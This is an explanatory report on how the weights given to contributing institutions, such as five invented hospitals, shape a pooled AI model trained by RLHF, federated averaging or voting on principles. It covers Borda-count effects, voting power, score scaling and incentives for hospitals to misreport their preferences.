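# How to weight institutions when their values are pooled into one AI model

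## What is pooled, and where the weights enter

Institutions sometimes train an AI model together. A group of hospitals may share an assistant for their doctors, and several countries may share a public chatbot. Each institution has its own judgements about how the model should behave, such as how cautious to be or how hard to press a recommendation. One model cannot follow all of these judgements where they conflict, so somebody has to combine them, and in doing so decides how much each institution counts.

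This report calls an institution that supplies such judgements a contributor, and the single model built from them the pooled model. A contributor's weight is the number that multiplies whatever it supplies, whether data, a trained model, a score or a vote. The weights sum to one. The obvious options are to weight contributors equally, or by the amount of data they supply, the number of people affected, or expertise. A less obvious option, from research on training across separate data holders, is to raise the weight of whichever contributor the model currently serves worst. Comparing these schemes first requires knowing what the weights multiply.

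### From preferences to behaviour

Pooling usually starts with preference data, records of which of two model answers a person judged better. One record might be a doctor's choice between two draft replies to a question about a painful knee, one that lists the possible treatments and one that urges physiotherapy.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard three-step method for turning such records into behaviour. Developers first train a language model to answer questions. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, a second model that scores answers to questions. Finally, they have the language model generate many answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

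The middle step rests on a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give each option a 50% probability of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scored option 73%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Developers fit the reward model by looking for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each record, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Training reduces the sum of these terms. Each record adds one term, so a contributor with more records has more terms in the sum unless somebody corrects for it.

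This procedure is now only one part of what developers do to a model after its initial training. Lambert lists it alongside imitating good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. But a program can't check how firmly a hospital's assistant should recommend a treatment, so developers still need people's preferences or written principles for questions like that.

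In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that applies voting theory to this kind of training, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue that when people really do hold different views, fitting a reward model aggregates their preferences. Conventionally, it is treated as plain estimation, with conflicting records read as noisy observations of one shared truth. Suppose 60% of the records favour the firm reply and 40% the cautious one. The best-fitting scores give the firm reply a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. That lead would be the same whether the doctors were split into two camps with opposite convictions or all wavered between the two replies.

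The last step, training the model on the scores, can then magnify the preference in the records. In the idealised case, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original model. If the original model was equally likely to give either reply, the trained model gives the firm reply 60% of the time with β at 1, which matches the records, and 98% of the time with β at 10.

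In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write the pooled preference as a sum of each group's preferences multiplied by the group's share, so the shares are weights even if nobody chose them. They consider two groups that are almost the same size and want opposite answers. If nothing holds the model near its starting point, it always gives the slightly larger group's answer, and a tiny shift in the shares is enough to reverse it.

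When there are more than two possible answers, the fitted scores rank them by how often each would beat a randomly drawn rival. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that this training already applies a voting rule, often without anyone intending it.

### Five hospitals

An invented case makes the schemes easier to compare. Five hospitals, A to E, want one assistant for their doctors, but they disagree about how firmly it should recommend a treatment. Firmness is scored from 0, where the assistant only lists the options, to 1, where it urges one of them.

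| Hospital | Preference records | People served | Accuracy on cases with an agreed answer | Preferred firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12,000 | 500,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 4,000 | 700,000 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 2,000 | 1,300,000 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| D | 1,000 | 320,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| E | 1,000 | 180,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Hospital A supplied 60% of the 20,000 records but serves about 17% of the 3 million people. Hospital C supplied 10% of the records but serves 43% of the people. The two hospitals are at opposite ends of the scale.

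### Training without moving the data

Hospitals may be unwilling, or legally unable, to copy sensitive records to a common server. Federated learning lets them train a model together by sharing only the results of training, while the data stay where they are. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced it at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for mobile phones, which hold private data such as typed messages and photographs.

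Their method, federated averaging, runs in rounds. A central server sends the current model to a set of contributors. Each one trains that model for a while on its own records and sends back the changed parameters, the long list of numbers that determine what the model does. The server then averages the lists:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_Kθ_K, usually with wᵢ = nᵢ/N

Here θᵢ is the set of parameters that contributor i returns, nᵢ is its number of records, and N is the total number of records. The server sends the averaged model out again, and the next round begins.

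The weights nᵢ/N follow from a decision to count every record equally. McMahan and colleagues start from the usual aim of machine learning, which is to minimize the average error over all N records. They then group the records by contributor, which makes that average equal to the sum of each contributor's average error multiplied by nᵢ/N. Counting records equally seemed harmless for phones, where McMahan and colleagues expected far more participants than records per participant. No single phone could hold 60% of the weight, but Hospital A does here.

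Averaging the parameters of separately trained models does not always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues tested it on handwritten digit recognition, using pairs of models trained on separate sets of 600 examples. The average performed badly when the two models started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it did much better on the full training set than either model alone. This is why every round of federated averaging starts from a common model.

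The technique can also be applied to preferences. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) used it to train a small model that predicts how a group of people would answer a survey question. Such a predictor can serve as a reward model. The contributors were national groups from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, and each group's weight was its share of the data. The federated version converged after 634 rounds, compared with 1,180 passes for a version with all the data in one place, though this comparison somewhat overstates its speed because each round included six passes of local training. It also matched the opinions of groups outside the training set about 4% better.

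*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) carries the process through to a finished language model. Each contributor trains a selector, a model that reads two answers and picks the better one. The server averages the selectors, uses the result to label pairs of the language model's answers, and trains the language model on those labels. The general formula gives each contributor a weight and requires only that the weights sum to one, so they need not be nᵢ/N.

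### Four places for a weight

The simplest place to apply the weights is the pooled dataset. If the hospitals pool their records, developers can give contributor i a weight wᵢ by multiplying the term for each of its records in the training total by wᵢN/nᵢ, where N is the total number of records and nᵢ is the number from contributor i. With equal weights of 0.2, this factor is one third for A's records and 4 for E's, so one judgement from E moves the reward model as much as twelve from A.

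An institution's weight by data volume depends heavily on what counts as a record. Developers often ask people to rank several answers to one question, then split the ranking into pairs. Lambert describes how OpenAI's InstructGPT project collected rankings of four to nine answers, which yield 6 to 36 pairs per question. Without a correction, questions with more answers dominate the training total, so the project averaged the pairs from each question. If each pair counts as a record, Hospital A's 12,000 records could come from 2,000 questions with four answers each, or from about 333 questions with nine. Its weight by data volume would be the same in both cases, even though the clinical ground covered would be very different.

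If several hospitals judge the same pairs, someone must also decide before training how to record their disagreements. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026), which maps the stages of development at which a wider public could have a say, distinguishes a single label per item from a label that preserves the split. The single label is usually settled by majority, sometimes with extra weight for reliable annotators. Under a majority label, a 3–2 division among the hospitals looks the same in the data as a unanimous verdict.

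In federated training, the server applies the weights to the model updates, as in the averaging formula above. It never receives the hospitals' records, so it can only scale the updates they send back.

Weights can also enter when reward scores are combined. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) keep one language model on the server and send its answers to the groups. Each group scores the answers locally and returns only the scores, which the server merges into one number for training. They compare using the average, the lowest score, the highest score and a weighting that adapts to how well the model has served each group so far, and they say the choice among these settles whose preferences come first.

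In the hospital example, the choice of weights can change which way training moves the assistant. Suppose each hospital scores an answer at 1 minus the distance between the answer's firmness and the firmness that hospital prefers. With equal weights, an answer at 0.8 averages 0.66 and an answer at 0.5 averages 0.80, so training moves the assistant towards the middle. With weights by data volume, the same scores average 0.855 for the answer at 0.8 and 0.755 for the answer at 0.5, so training moves it towards firmness.

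Scores also have to share a scale, since a hospital that spread its scores over a wider range would have more influence at the same weight. In *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), a later version of the method, all scores run from 0 to 1. In both versions, the plain average gives every group the same weight, but the predictor that produces each group's scores was trained by federated averaging, with weights by data volume. One pipeline can thus contain two weighting schemes, and a developer who reports only the equal weights in the final average leaves out the weighting used to train the predictor.

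Contributors can also vote on written principles. In constitutional AI, developers give a model a list of principles, called a constitution, which the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. This replaces many individual preference records. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes the change as a move from voting between two answers to voting for general rules.

The best-known trial with public input is *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Huang and colleagues. About 1,000 US adults took part. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports 1,127 proposed statements and 38,252 votes, which produced a constitution of 75 clauses. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers used the votes to select statements, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and trained a model on the result. A group of institutions could do the same and multiply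 each institution's votes by its weight.

A weight applied at this point affects the model's behaviour only indirectly. Huang and colleagues acknowledge making several subjective decisions when they turned free text into principles, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. A hospital could win the vote on a principle and the model could still favour a competing one in practice.

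### What a weight can mean

People who argue about weights often have different things in mind, one of which is how well the developers know a contributor's values. More records improve that knowledge, but with quickly diminishing returns. If the records are independent and a hospital's doctors split about evenly on some question, 1,000 records are enough to estimate the split to within about 3 percentage points, and 12,000 records to within about 1 point. The developers therefore know A's values somewhat better than D's, but not by enough to explain a weight twelve times as large.

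How much a contributor's values should count does not depend on how much data it supplies. Hospital C's position would deserve the same consideration whether its doctors had filled in 200 records or 200,000. Bachmann and colleagues observe that a system may affect some parties more than others, and that the parties may therefore deserve different consideration. That is a reason to look at the people each hospital serves. Accuracy is another reason to weight hospitals differently, but only to the extent that the question has a right answer and some hospitals are better at finding it.

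The other contributors may also owe an institution something for taking part. Hospital A's twelve thousand judgements took many hours of doctors' time, and it could naturally feel that it had earned something. Bachmann and colleagues endorse a complaint from earlier work on participation that the people whose data make AI systems possible typically get no recognition, no payment and little influence over the design. The other four hospitals could pay A, credit it or give it cheaper access to the assistant instead of giving it more influence, and settle the question of firmness on other grounds.

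The problem is that wᵢ combines three things in a single number. In the standard formula, nᵢ/N rises when the developers know a hospital's values better and when the hospital has done more work, and it also sets how much the hospital's values count. Anyone who defends or attacks such a weight needs to say which of these it is for.

### The same hospitals under four schemes

The table below applies four schemes to the hospitals' preferred settings. The expertise weights come from a standard formula that converts each hospital's accuracy into the logarithm of its odds of being right. The table omits worst-served weighting because those weights change during training, depending on how well the pooled model fits each hospital.

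| Scheme | A | B | C | D | E | Weighted average | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data volume | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.655 | 0.8 |
| Equal | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.46 | 0.4 |
| Population | 0.167 | 0.233 | 0.433 | 0.107 | 0.060 | 0.416 | 0.3 |
| Expertise | 0.356 | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.53 | 0.6 |

The weighted average multiplies each hospital's preferred setting by its weight and adds up the results. Under data volume that is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.655. The weighted median is the setting at which the running total of weights, added from the least firm hospital to the firmest, reaches one half. Under population weights, C has a weight of 0.433 and D raises the total to 0.540, so the median is D's setting, 0.3. The two columns differ because the average depends on how far each hospital's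 setting is from the others, while the median depends only on where the running total reaches one half.

Neither column predicts exactly what a trained assistant would do. Averaging the parameters of several neural networks does not necessarily average their behaviour, and the final stage of training can exaggerate a narrow lead, as the 60–40 example showed. But the hospitals' views are the same under all four schemes, so the figures isolate the effect of the weights. The average ranges from 0.416 to 0.655 and the median from 0.3 to 0.8.

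The choice of weights can also change the result of a vote on a principle. Suppose the hospitals vote on whether the assistant should lean towards recommending one treatment, and each votes yes if its preferred setting is above 0.5. A and B vote yes, and the other three vote no. The principle passes with 80% of the weight if the hospitals are weighted by data volume, and with 57% if they are weighted by expertise. It fails with 40% if they are weighted equally or by population.

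## Why equal weights need not mean equal influence

Suppose the five hospitals each have a weight of 0.2, and developers set the assistant's firmness at the median of their preferred settings. The median is Hospital E's setting, 0.4. If E came to prefer 0.5, the assistant's setting would rise to 0.5, but if A went from 0.8 to 0.9, it would stay the same. Only E can move the result by changing its preference slightly, even though all five hospitals have equal weights.

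A contributor's influence is how much the pooled model would change if that contributor's judgements changed. It depends on the contributor's weight, the rule for combining judgements, and what the other contributors want. If developers took the average instead of the median, equal weights would give equal influence, because any hospital that changed its preferred setting by 0.1 would change the assistant's setting by 0.02.

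### Averages and medians

Developers who train on reward scores choose how quickly a hospital's score falls as an answer moves away from what the hospital wants. That choice determines whether the hospitals' preferences are combined by an average or a median, though the developers may never consciously choose between the two. Training moves the model toward the firmness x that gives the highest weighted sum of scores. Let pᵢ be the firmness that hospital i prefers.

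If the loss grows with the square of the distance, hospital i's score is −(x − pᵢ)². The weighted sum is highest where its slope is zero:

w₁(p₁ − x) + w₂(p₂ − x) + … + w₅(p₅ − x) = 0

Because the weights sum to one, x is the weighted average w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₅p₅. Under this rule, a hospital far from x pulls on it harder than a nearer hospital of equal weight, because each further step away from x adds more to a hospital's loss than the step before.

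If the loss is plain distance, the score is −|x − pᵢ|. A small step up then raises the score of every hospital above x by the size of the step and lowers the score of every hospital below x by the same amount, however far away they are. The step raises the weighted total as long as the hospitals above x have more weight than those below. The best x is therefore the weighted median, where a step in either direction no longer raises the total. The earlier example scored answers at 1 minus the distance, so with equal weights its best answer is 0.4, with an average score of 0.82.

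The right curve depends on how much worse a hospital finds a large departure than a small one, and developers often assume this without asking. Their assumption can change the result a lot. With data-volume weights, squared distance puts the assistant at 0.655, while plain distance puts it at 0.8 and Hospital A alone determines the result.

### Voting power

In a yes-or-no vote on a written principle, a hospital's vote either changes the outcome or makes no difference. The natural measure of its influence is voting power, the chance that its vote decides the outcome. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, trace this measure to a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose. It assumes that every voter says yes or no independently, with even odds. A voter's power is then the share of all combinations of the other votes in which that voter could tip the result. The American jurist John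 Banzhaf reinvented the idea in 1965. The Banzhaf index divides each voter's power by the total for all voters, so that the shares sum to one.

In a majority vote with population weights, hospital C has 0.433 of the weight and wins with the support of any one of A, B or D. If only E supports it, C loses, because C and E have 0.493 together and A, B and D have 0.507. The other four hospitals can vote in 16 ways, and C decides the outcome in the 12 where one or two of A, B and D vote yes. Hospital A decides the outcome in only 4 of its 16 cases, when C votes yes and B and D vote no, or when B and D vote yes and C votes no, with E voting either way. B and D also decide the outcome in 4 cases each, and E in none.

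Voting power is therefore 0.75 for C, 0.25 each for A, B and D, and 0 for E. The Banzhaf index is 0.5 for C, 1/6 each for A, B and D, and 0 for E. Hospital B has the same power as D, though it serves more than twice as many people. E's 180,000 people count in the weights, but E's vote can't affect the result.

The same calculation for all four schemes gives these chances of deciding a majority vote:

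| Scheme | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data volume | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Population | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Expertise | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The threshold matters as much as the weights. If a principle needed at least 60% of the population weight, E would decide the vote whenever C and D were in favour and A and B were against, which gives it a voting power of 1/16. C would gain a veto, because the other four hospitals together have less than 57% of the weight. A consortium therefore hasn't decided how much say each member has until it sets both the weights and the threshold. Square-root weights, one proposal for countries of different sizes, are derived from this kind of calculation.

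The best-known real case is Luxembourg in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. From 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (2015) explains that Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because each of them had an even number. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) credits Brams and Affuso with probably the first academic demonstration of this, in 1976, after the rule had gone out of use.

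Luxembourg would still have been on the winning side in half of all possible votes. Felsenthal and Machover point out that even a powerless voter achieves this by luck, so a hospital's record of getting its way is poor evidence that its vote affected the outcome. They also found that Luxembourg's power rose when new members joined in 1973. CVCE's *Evolution of the vote by qualified majority within the Council* (2016) shows that Luxembourg went from 1 vote to 2 that year, while France went from 4 to 10. Luxembourg's share of the votes fell, but its vote could now sometimes change the outcome.

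The textbook version leaves out a second voting rule, as Mayer showed in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018). Twelve votes were enough only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission. Other weighted votes also needed the approval of four countries. In those cases France, Germany and Italy could reach 12 votes together but still needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg. This gave Luxembourg a voting power of 1/32. Mayer adds that Luxembourg coordinated closely with Belgium and the Netherlands, so it could affect the outcome before anyone voted.

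Real voters rarely behave like independent coin flips. Felsenthal and Machover defend the assumption that they do as a way to isolate the power that comes from the rule itself, just as people can be equal before the law however they fare in life. That is reasonable when a consortium is writing its rules and doesn't know what questions will come up, but the assumption is a worse guide to a particular dispute. C and D are close together on the firmness scale, so they would probably vote together on most questions about firmness, and with population weights they hold 54% of the vote between them. On those questions A and B would have no more say than E.

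### The scale of the scores

The weighted sum multiplies each hospital's score by its weight, so multiplying A's scores by ten has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten. Suppose all five hospitals have an official weight of 0.2, but A scores answers from 0 to 10 and the others from 0 to 1. A then has an effective weight of 10/14, or 0.71, and the others have 0.07 each. The weighted average rises from 0.46 to 0.68, and the weighted median becomes A's setting.

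This can happen without anyone cheating. If developers fit a separate reward model for each hospital, the Bradley–Terry formula scales each hospital's scores by how consistently its doctors choose. The 60–40 split in the earlier example gave the firm reply a lead of 0.41 points, while a 99–1 split would give it 4.6. If the developers then add the scores with equal weights, one hospital that favours the firm reply 99–1 outweighs eleven that favour the cautious reply 60–40. If they had pooled the same number of records from each hospital instead, five of the cautious hospitals would have outweighed it. Agreement among doctors is also a poor measure of how much a question matters, since they may be almost unanimous on something trivial.

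Rescaling every hospital's scores to run from 0 to 1, the remedy mentioned earlier, also shifts influence. With plain distance as the loss, the worst setting for A is 0, which is 0.8 away from what it wants, and the worst setting for E is 1, which is 0.6 away. Rescaling therefore divides A's scores by 0.8 and E's by 0.6. With equal official weights, E's effective weight rises to 0.23 and A's falls to 0.17. Hospitals that want settings near the middle gain influence because their largest possible loss is smaller, so their scores are divided by a smaller number.

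Behind this is an old problem in economics: how to compare the strength of one party's preferences with another's. The standard argument for adding weighted scores at all comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a precise version of his theorem, with these assumptions:

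- Every party, and whoever judges on behalf of the group, ranks gambles over the possible outcomes in line with the standard axioms of expected utility.
- If every party finds one gamble at least as good as another, the group does too, and if some party also strictly prefers it, so does the group.
- For each party there is some pair of gambles that matters to that party and leaves all the others indifferent.

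The group's utility must then equal a weighted sum of the parties' utilities plus a constant, with every weight positive. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to justify considering only weighted sums when training a model on several people's preferences.

This is a good argument for using a weighted sum, but it doesn't determine the weights. A party's choices among gambles fix its utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit. If we multiply A's utilities by ten and divide A's weight by ten, the group's ranking stays the same, so a weight of 0.2 has no meaning until someone chooses the units. The economist Amartya Sen, and later Weymark, raised a deeper objection. Other numerical scales, including curved versions of the theorem's utilities, represent the same preferences equally well,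 and on those scales the group's ranking is no longer a weighted sum. The theorem alone therefore can't establish that its utilities measure how well off anyone is.

Karni and Weymark answer by explicitly choosing a scale. They set each party's best outcome at 1 and its worst at 0, and use gambles to place everything in between. If Hospital E is indifferent between a firmness of 0.6 and a 70% chance of its best setting (with a 30% chance of its worst), then 0.6 has a utility of 0.7 for E. They derive equal weights by adding the principle that the group should be indifferent when two parties disagree with equal strength on this scale and nobody else cares.

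They acknowledge that using this scale to compare parties is a moral judgement, one that treats everyone as having the same capacity to benefit. That seems a reasonable default for hospitals that disagree about tone, but it is less reasonable if the choice of firmness greatly affects the health of C's patients and barely affects B's. Scores from 0 to 1 don't reflect that difference in stakes, so the consortium would have to adjust the weights to account for it.

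Ordinary preference data can't show how much each population would benefit from a particular answer, because two populations can make identical choices even though one would benefit much more on average. Halpern and colleagues describe partial remedies. Under suitable assumptions, two comparisons from each person reveal much more than one, and the time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

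### What standard reward learning favours

Developers who pool the records and fit a single reward model don't have to put several sets of scores on a common scale. The model instead ranks answers by the Borda count, introduced earlier, which is each answer's average win rate against randomly chosen alternatives.

When the model fits the data as well as possible, no small change to an answer's score improves the fit, so the model's predicted average win rate for each answer must equal the actual one. The predicted rate rises with the score along the same curve for every answer, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) established this result for preference data that mix people with different values. The result assumes unlimited data and a model that can give every answer its own score,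 so in practice it holds approximately.

Suppose the hospitals compare three replies with firmness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Each hospital always picks the reply closer to its preferred setting, every pair comes up equally often, and the developers use population weights.

| Reply | Weight of hospitals that rank it first | Average chance of beating a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious (0.2) | 0.540 | 0.570 |
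| Middle (0.5) | 0.293 | 0.647 |
| Firm (0.8) | 0.167 | 0.283 |

Hospitals C and D hold a majority of the weight and rank the cautious reply first, so it would beat either rival in a direct vote. Standard reward learning still gives the middle reply the highest score, because no hospital ranks it last. If the developers had first replaced each set of conflicting judgements with a majority label, the cautious reply would have ranked first. Halpern and colleagues identify that procedure as a different voting rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win.

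The Borda count favors broadly acceptable answers, which may be just what a consortium wants. Critics usually complain that it rewards blandness. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example with three equally large groups of readers. One strongly wants long summaries, another strongly wants short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each benefit readers more on average than medium ones do, but medium ones narrowly win the Borda count.

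The result also depends on which answers the developers choose to compare, so whoever picks those answers can influence the result without changing any institution's weight. In the hospital example, the middle reply wins mainly because it does so well against the firm one. If firm replies made up less than about 15% of the sampled answers, the cautious reply would come first, even with the same hospitals, weights and opinions. Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people about their interest in buying an electric car. A modest change in how often each option appeared as a rival changed which one the Borda count ranked first.

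A minority's strong preferences can lose to a majority's weak ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for US college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on users' preferences therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, although the students who need them lose far more than the others gain. Numerical ratings would fix this, because a model fitted to them by least squares learns the average rating. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that favoring whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

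Their main experiment shows how equal shares of data can have unequal effects. They used a public dataset in which half the comparisons rewarded helpful answers and half rewarded harmless ones. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to ordinary questions |
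|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept about 81% of the helpful half's advantage at judging helpfulness, but achieved only 56% of the possible reduction in harmful choices. The two measures aren't directly comparable, so the percentages don't show exactly how much influence each half had, but the helpful half clearly lost less in the merger.

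A consortium is better placed than most developers to avoid the Borda rule. Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can reliably learn the average of people's reward scores from anonymous comparisons. But the consortium's developers know which hospital each record came from, so they could fit scores for each hospital and average those, as long as they also dealt with the problem of scale. The Borda rule would still apply to the pooling of doctors within each hospital.

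### When technical settings matter more than the choice of people

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues used real feedback to test how much such choices matter. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. When several people rated the same answer, they disagreed roughly 85% of the time. The researchers then trained seven language models on different versions of the ratings and measured how toxic the models' answers were.

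Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. The method of handling disagreement among raters made more than twice as much difference. Training on every individual rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the original models, while training on the majority's rating lowered it by 0.158, a gap of 0.084. Training only on answers on which all raters agreed lowered it by just 0.039, though this may partly be because so little data remained. Training on five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for two-point ratings.

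The training method had an even larger effect. When Ali and colleagues trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, lowered toxicity by 0.159. A method that has the model generate several answers and reinforces the higher-scoring ones lowered it by only 0.020.

The comparison between women and men used a separate model for each group, so it doesn't measure how much influence either would have in a shared model. But it suggests that an engineer's choice of label format could change a consortium's model more than its carefully negotiated weights do.

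### Who gains by exaggerating

So far the hospitals have reported their preferences honestly, but averaging gives them a reason to exaggerate. With equal weights and honest reports, the assistant ends up at 0.46. Hospital A wants 0.8, and it can raise the result to 0.50 by reporting 1. C can pull the other way by reporting 0. If each hospital keeps adjusting its report until it can do no better, A and B report 1, the other three report 0, and the assistant ends up at 0.4. The developers then learn little more than which side each hospital is on.

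A median removes the incentive to misreport. With honest reports, the equal-weight median is 0.4. It stays at 0.4 whether A reports 0.8 or 1. If A reports a value below 0.4, the median can only fall, and A wants it higher. The same is true of B. C and D want a lower median, but misreporting can only raise it or leave it unchanged. E already has the value it wants. The argument also works for unequal weights, as long as the hospitals can't change the weights through their reports.

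In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin proved a general version of this result for single-peaked preferences, where each party has one favourite point on a line and likes settings less the further they are from it in either direction. If a rule treats all parties alike, uses only their reported favourites and never lets anyone gain by misreporting, it must choose the median of the reports, sometimes with a few fixed points added. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, presents the theorem as a way around the impossibility results that affect voting in general.

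The Borda count lacks this protection. In the example with three replies, Hospital C wants the cautious reply, but the middle one wins. If C falsely claims to prefer the firm reply to the middle one, the middle reply's score drops from 0.647 to 0.43 and the cautious reply wins with 0.57. C would only have to mislabel one kind of comparison, and its records would look like any other hospital's. Rules that favour whoever the model serves worst can also reward exaggeration, since a hospital may gain by looking dissatisfied.

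Medians ignore how far a hospital is from the median and how much it cares. They are also harder to apply to a whole model, whose behaviour varies in many ways at once. Wojtowicz and colleagues study this harder case, assuming that each party's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of an answer. One rule that never rewards lying holds a separate vote on each question the model will face and counts only the direction of each party's preference. They also describe work by Kleine Buening and colleagues, who estimate preferences from noisy comparisons and combine the estimates with a median, which removes most of the benefit of lying.

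A lottery that picks one hospital at random and follows its wishes also gives hospitals no reason to misreport what they want. If each hospital's chance of selection equals its weight, so does its voting power. With population weights, E would decide 6% of the time instead of never. Few hospitals would want a clinical assistant whose manner depended on a draw, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, a single fixed model can give every party the same expected benefit as the lottery.

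## Weighting by data volume

Suppose doctors at every hospital compare the same two draft replies, one firm and one cautious, and the share of each hospital's records that favour the firm reply equals its preferred firmness. Then 80% of Hospital A's records favour the firm reply, compared with 20% of Hospital C's. If the developers fit a reward model to all 20,000 records, the fitted probability for the firm reply is 65.5%, the share of records that favour it, so training makes the assistant firmer. If every hospital had supplied the same number of records, that share would have been 46%, and training would have made the assistant more cautious.

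Hospital A gets 60% of the weight in this example because the loss is summed over records, not because anyone chose that figure. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, use the same procedure as the baseline for their reward model experiments and call it unweighted, because every record has a weight of one. For federated training of language models, *Fed-GRPO* (2026) still treats weighting by dataset size or uniform weighting as the standard choice.

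Weighting by data volume, the default, sometimes makes little difference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) averages its results by record and also by annotator, so that prolific annotators don't dominate, and the two averages differ by less than one point in every category. Counting by record changes the outcome only when the prolific contributors want something different from the rest, as Hospital A does.

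### The argument from precision

A statistician could defend volume weights with three premises:

1. All the records are noisy evidence about one shared quantity, such as the right degree of firmness.
2. The records are independent and equally noisy.
3. The consortium should estimate the shared quantity as precisely as possible.

Let m be the variance of a single record. The average of hospital i's records then has variance m/nᵢ, and a weighted average of the five hospitals has variance

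m(w₁²/n₁ + w₂²/n₂ + … + w₅²/n₅)

This is smallest when each weight is nᵢ/N, so the conclusion follows from the premises.

The gain in precision is tiny, though. For yes-or-no records on an evenly split question, m is 0.25. Volume weights then give a standard error of 0.0035 on the firmness scale, and equal weights give 0.0053. Switching from one to the other moves the answer from 0.655 to 0.46, a change more than a hundred times the difference in precision. If the hospitals were all measuring the same quantity, the two answers would almost always be within about 0.01 of each other. So the hospitals are not all measuring the same quantity, and the argument must be revised to allow for disagreement among them.

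### Adding disagreement

Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, provide such a version. They imagine hospitals that could each fit a model to their own data or combine their models by federated averaging. Each hospital has its own true value, and these true values vary around a common average with variance s2. Each hospital sees its own value only through nᵢ records with variance m. Pooling reduces the noise but pulls every hospital's estimate towards the others' values. With volume weights, hospital j's expected squared error is

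errⱼ = m/N + s2 × [(sum of nᵢ² over the other hospitals) + (N − nⱼ)²] / N²

The first term is sampling noise, and the second is disagreement between institutions. If every hospital contributes more records, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second stays the same as long as the hospitals' shares don't change.

Donahue and Kleinberg also give the error for any other weights. The disagreement part has two sources: the other hospitals' values enter the pooled estimate with weights wᵢ, and hospital j's own value is missing from it to the extent of 1 − wⱼ. When the weights sum to one, the whole expression simplifies to

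errⱼ = Σ wᵢ²(s2 + m/nᵢ) + s2(1 − 2wⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the hospitals. Only the last term differs from one hospital to another.

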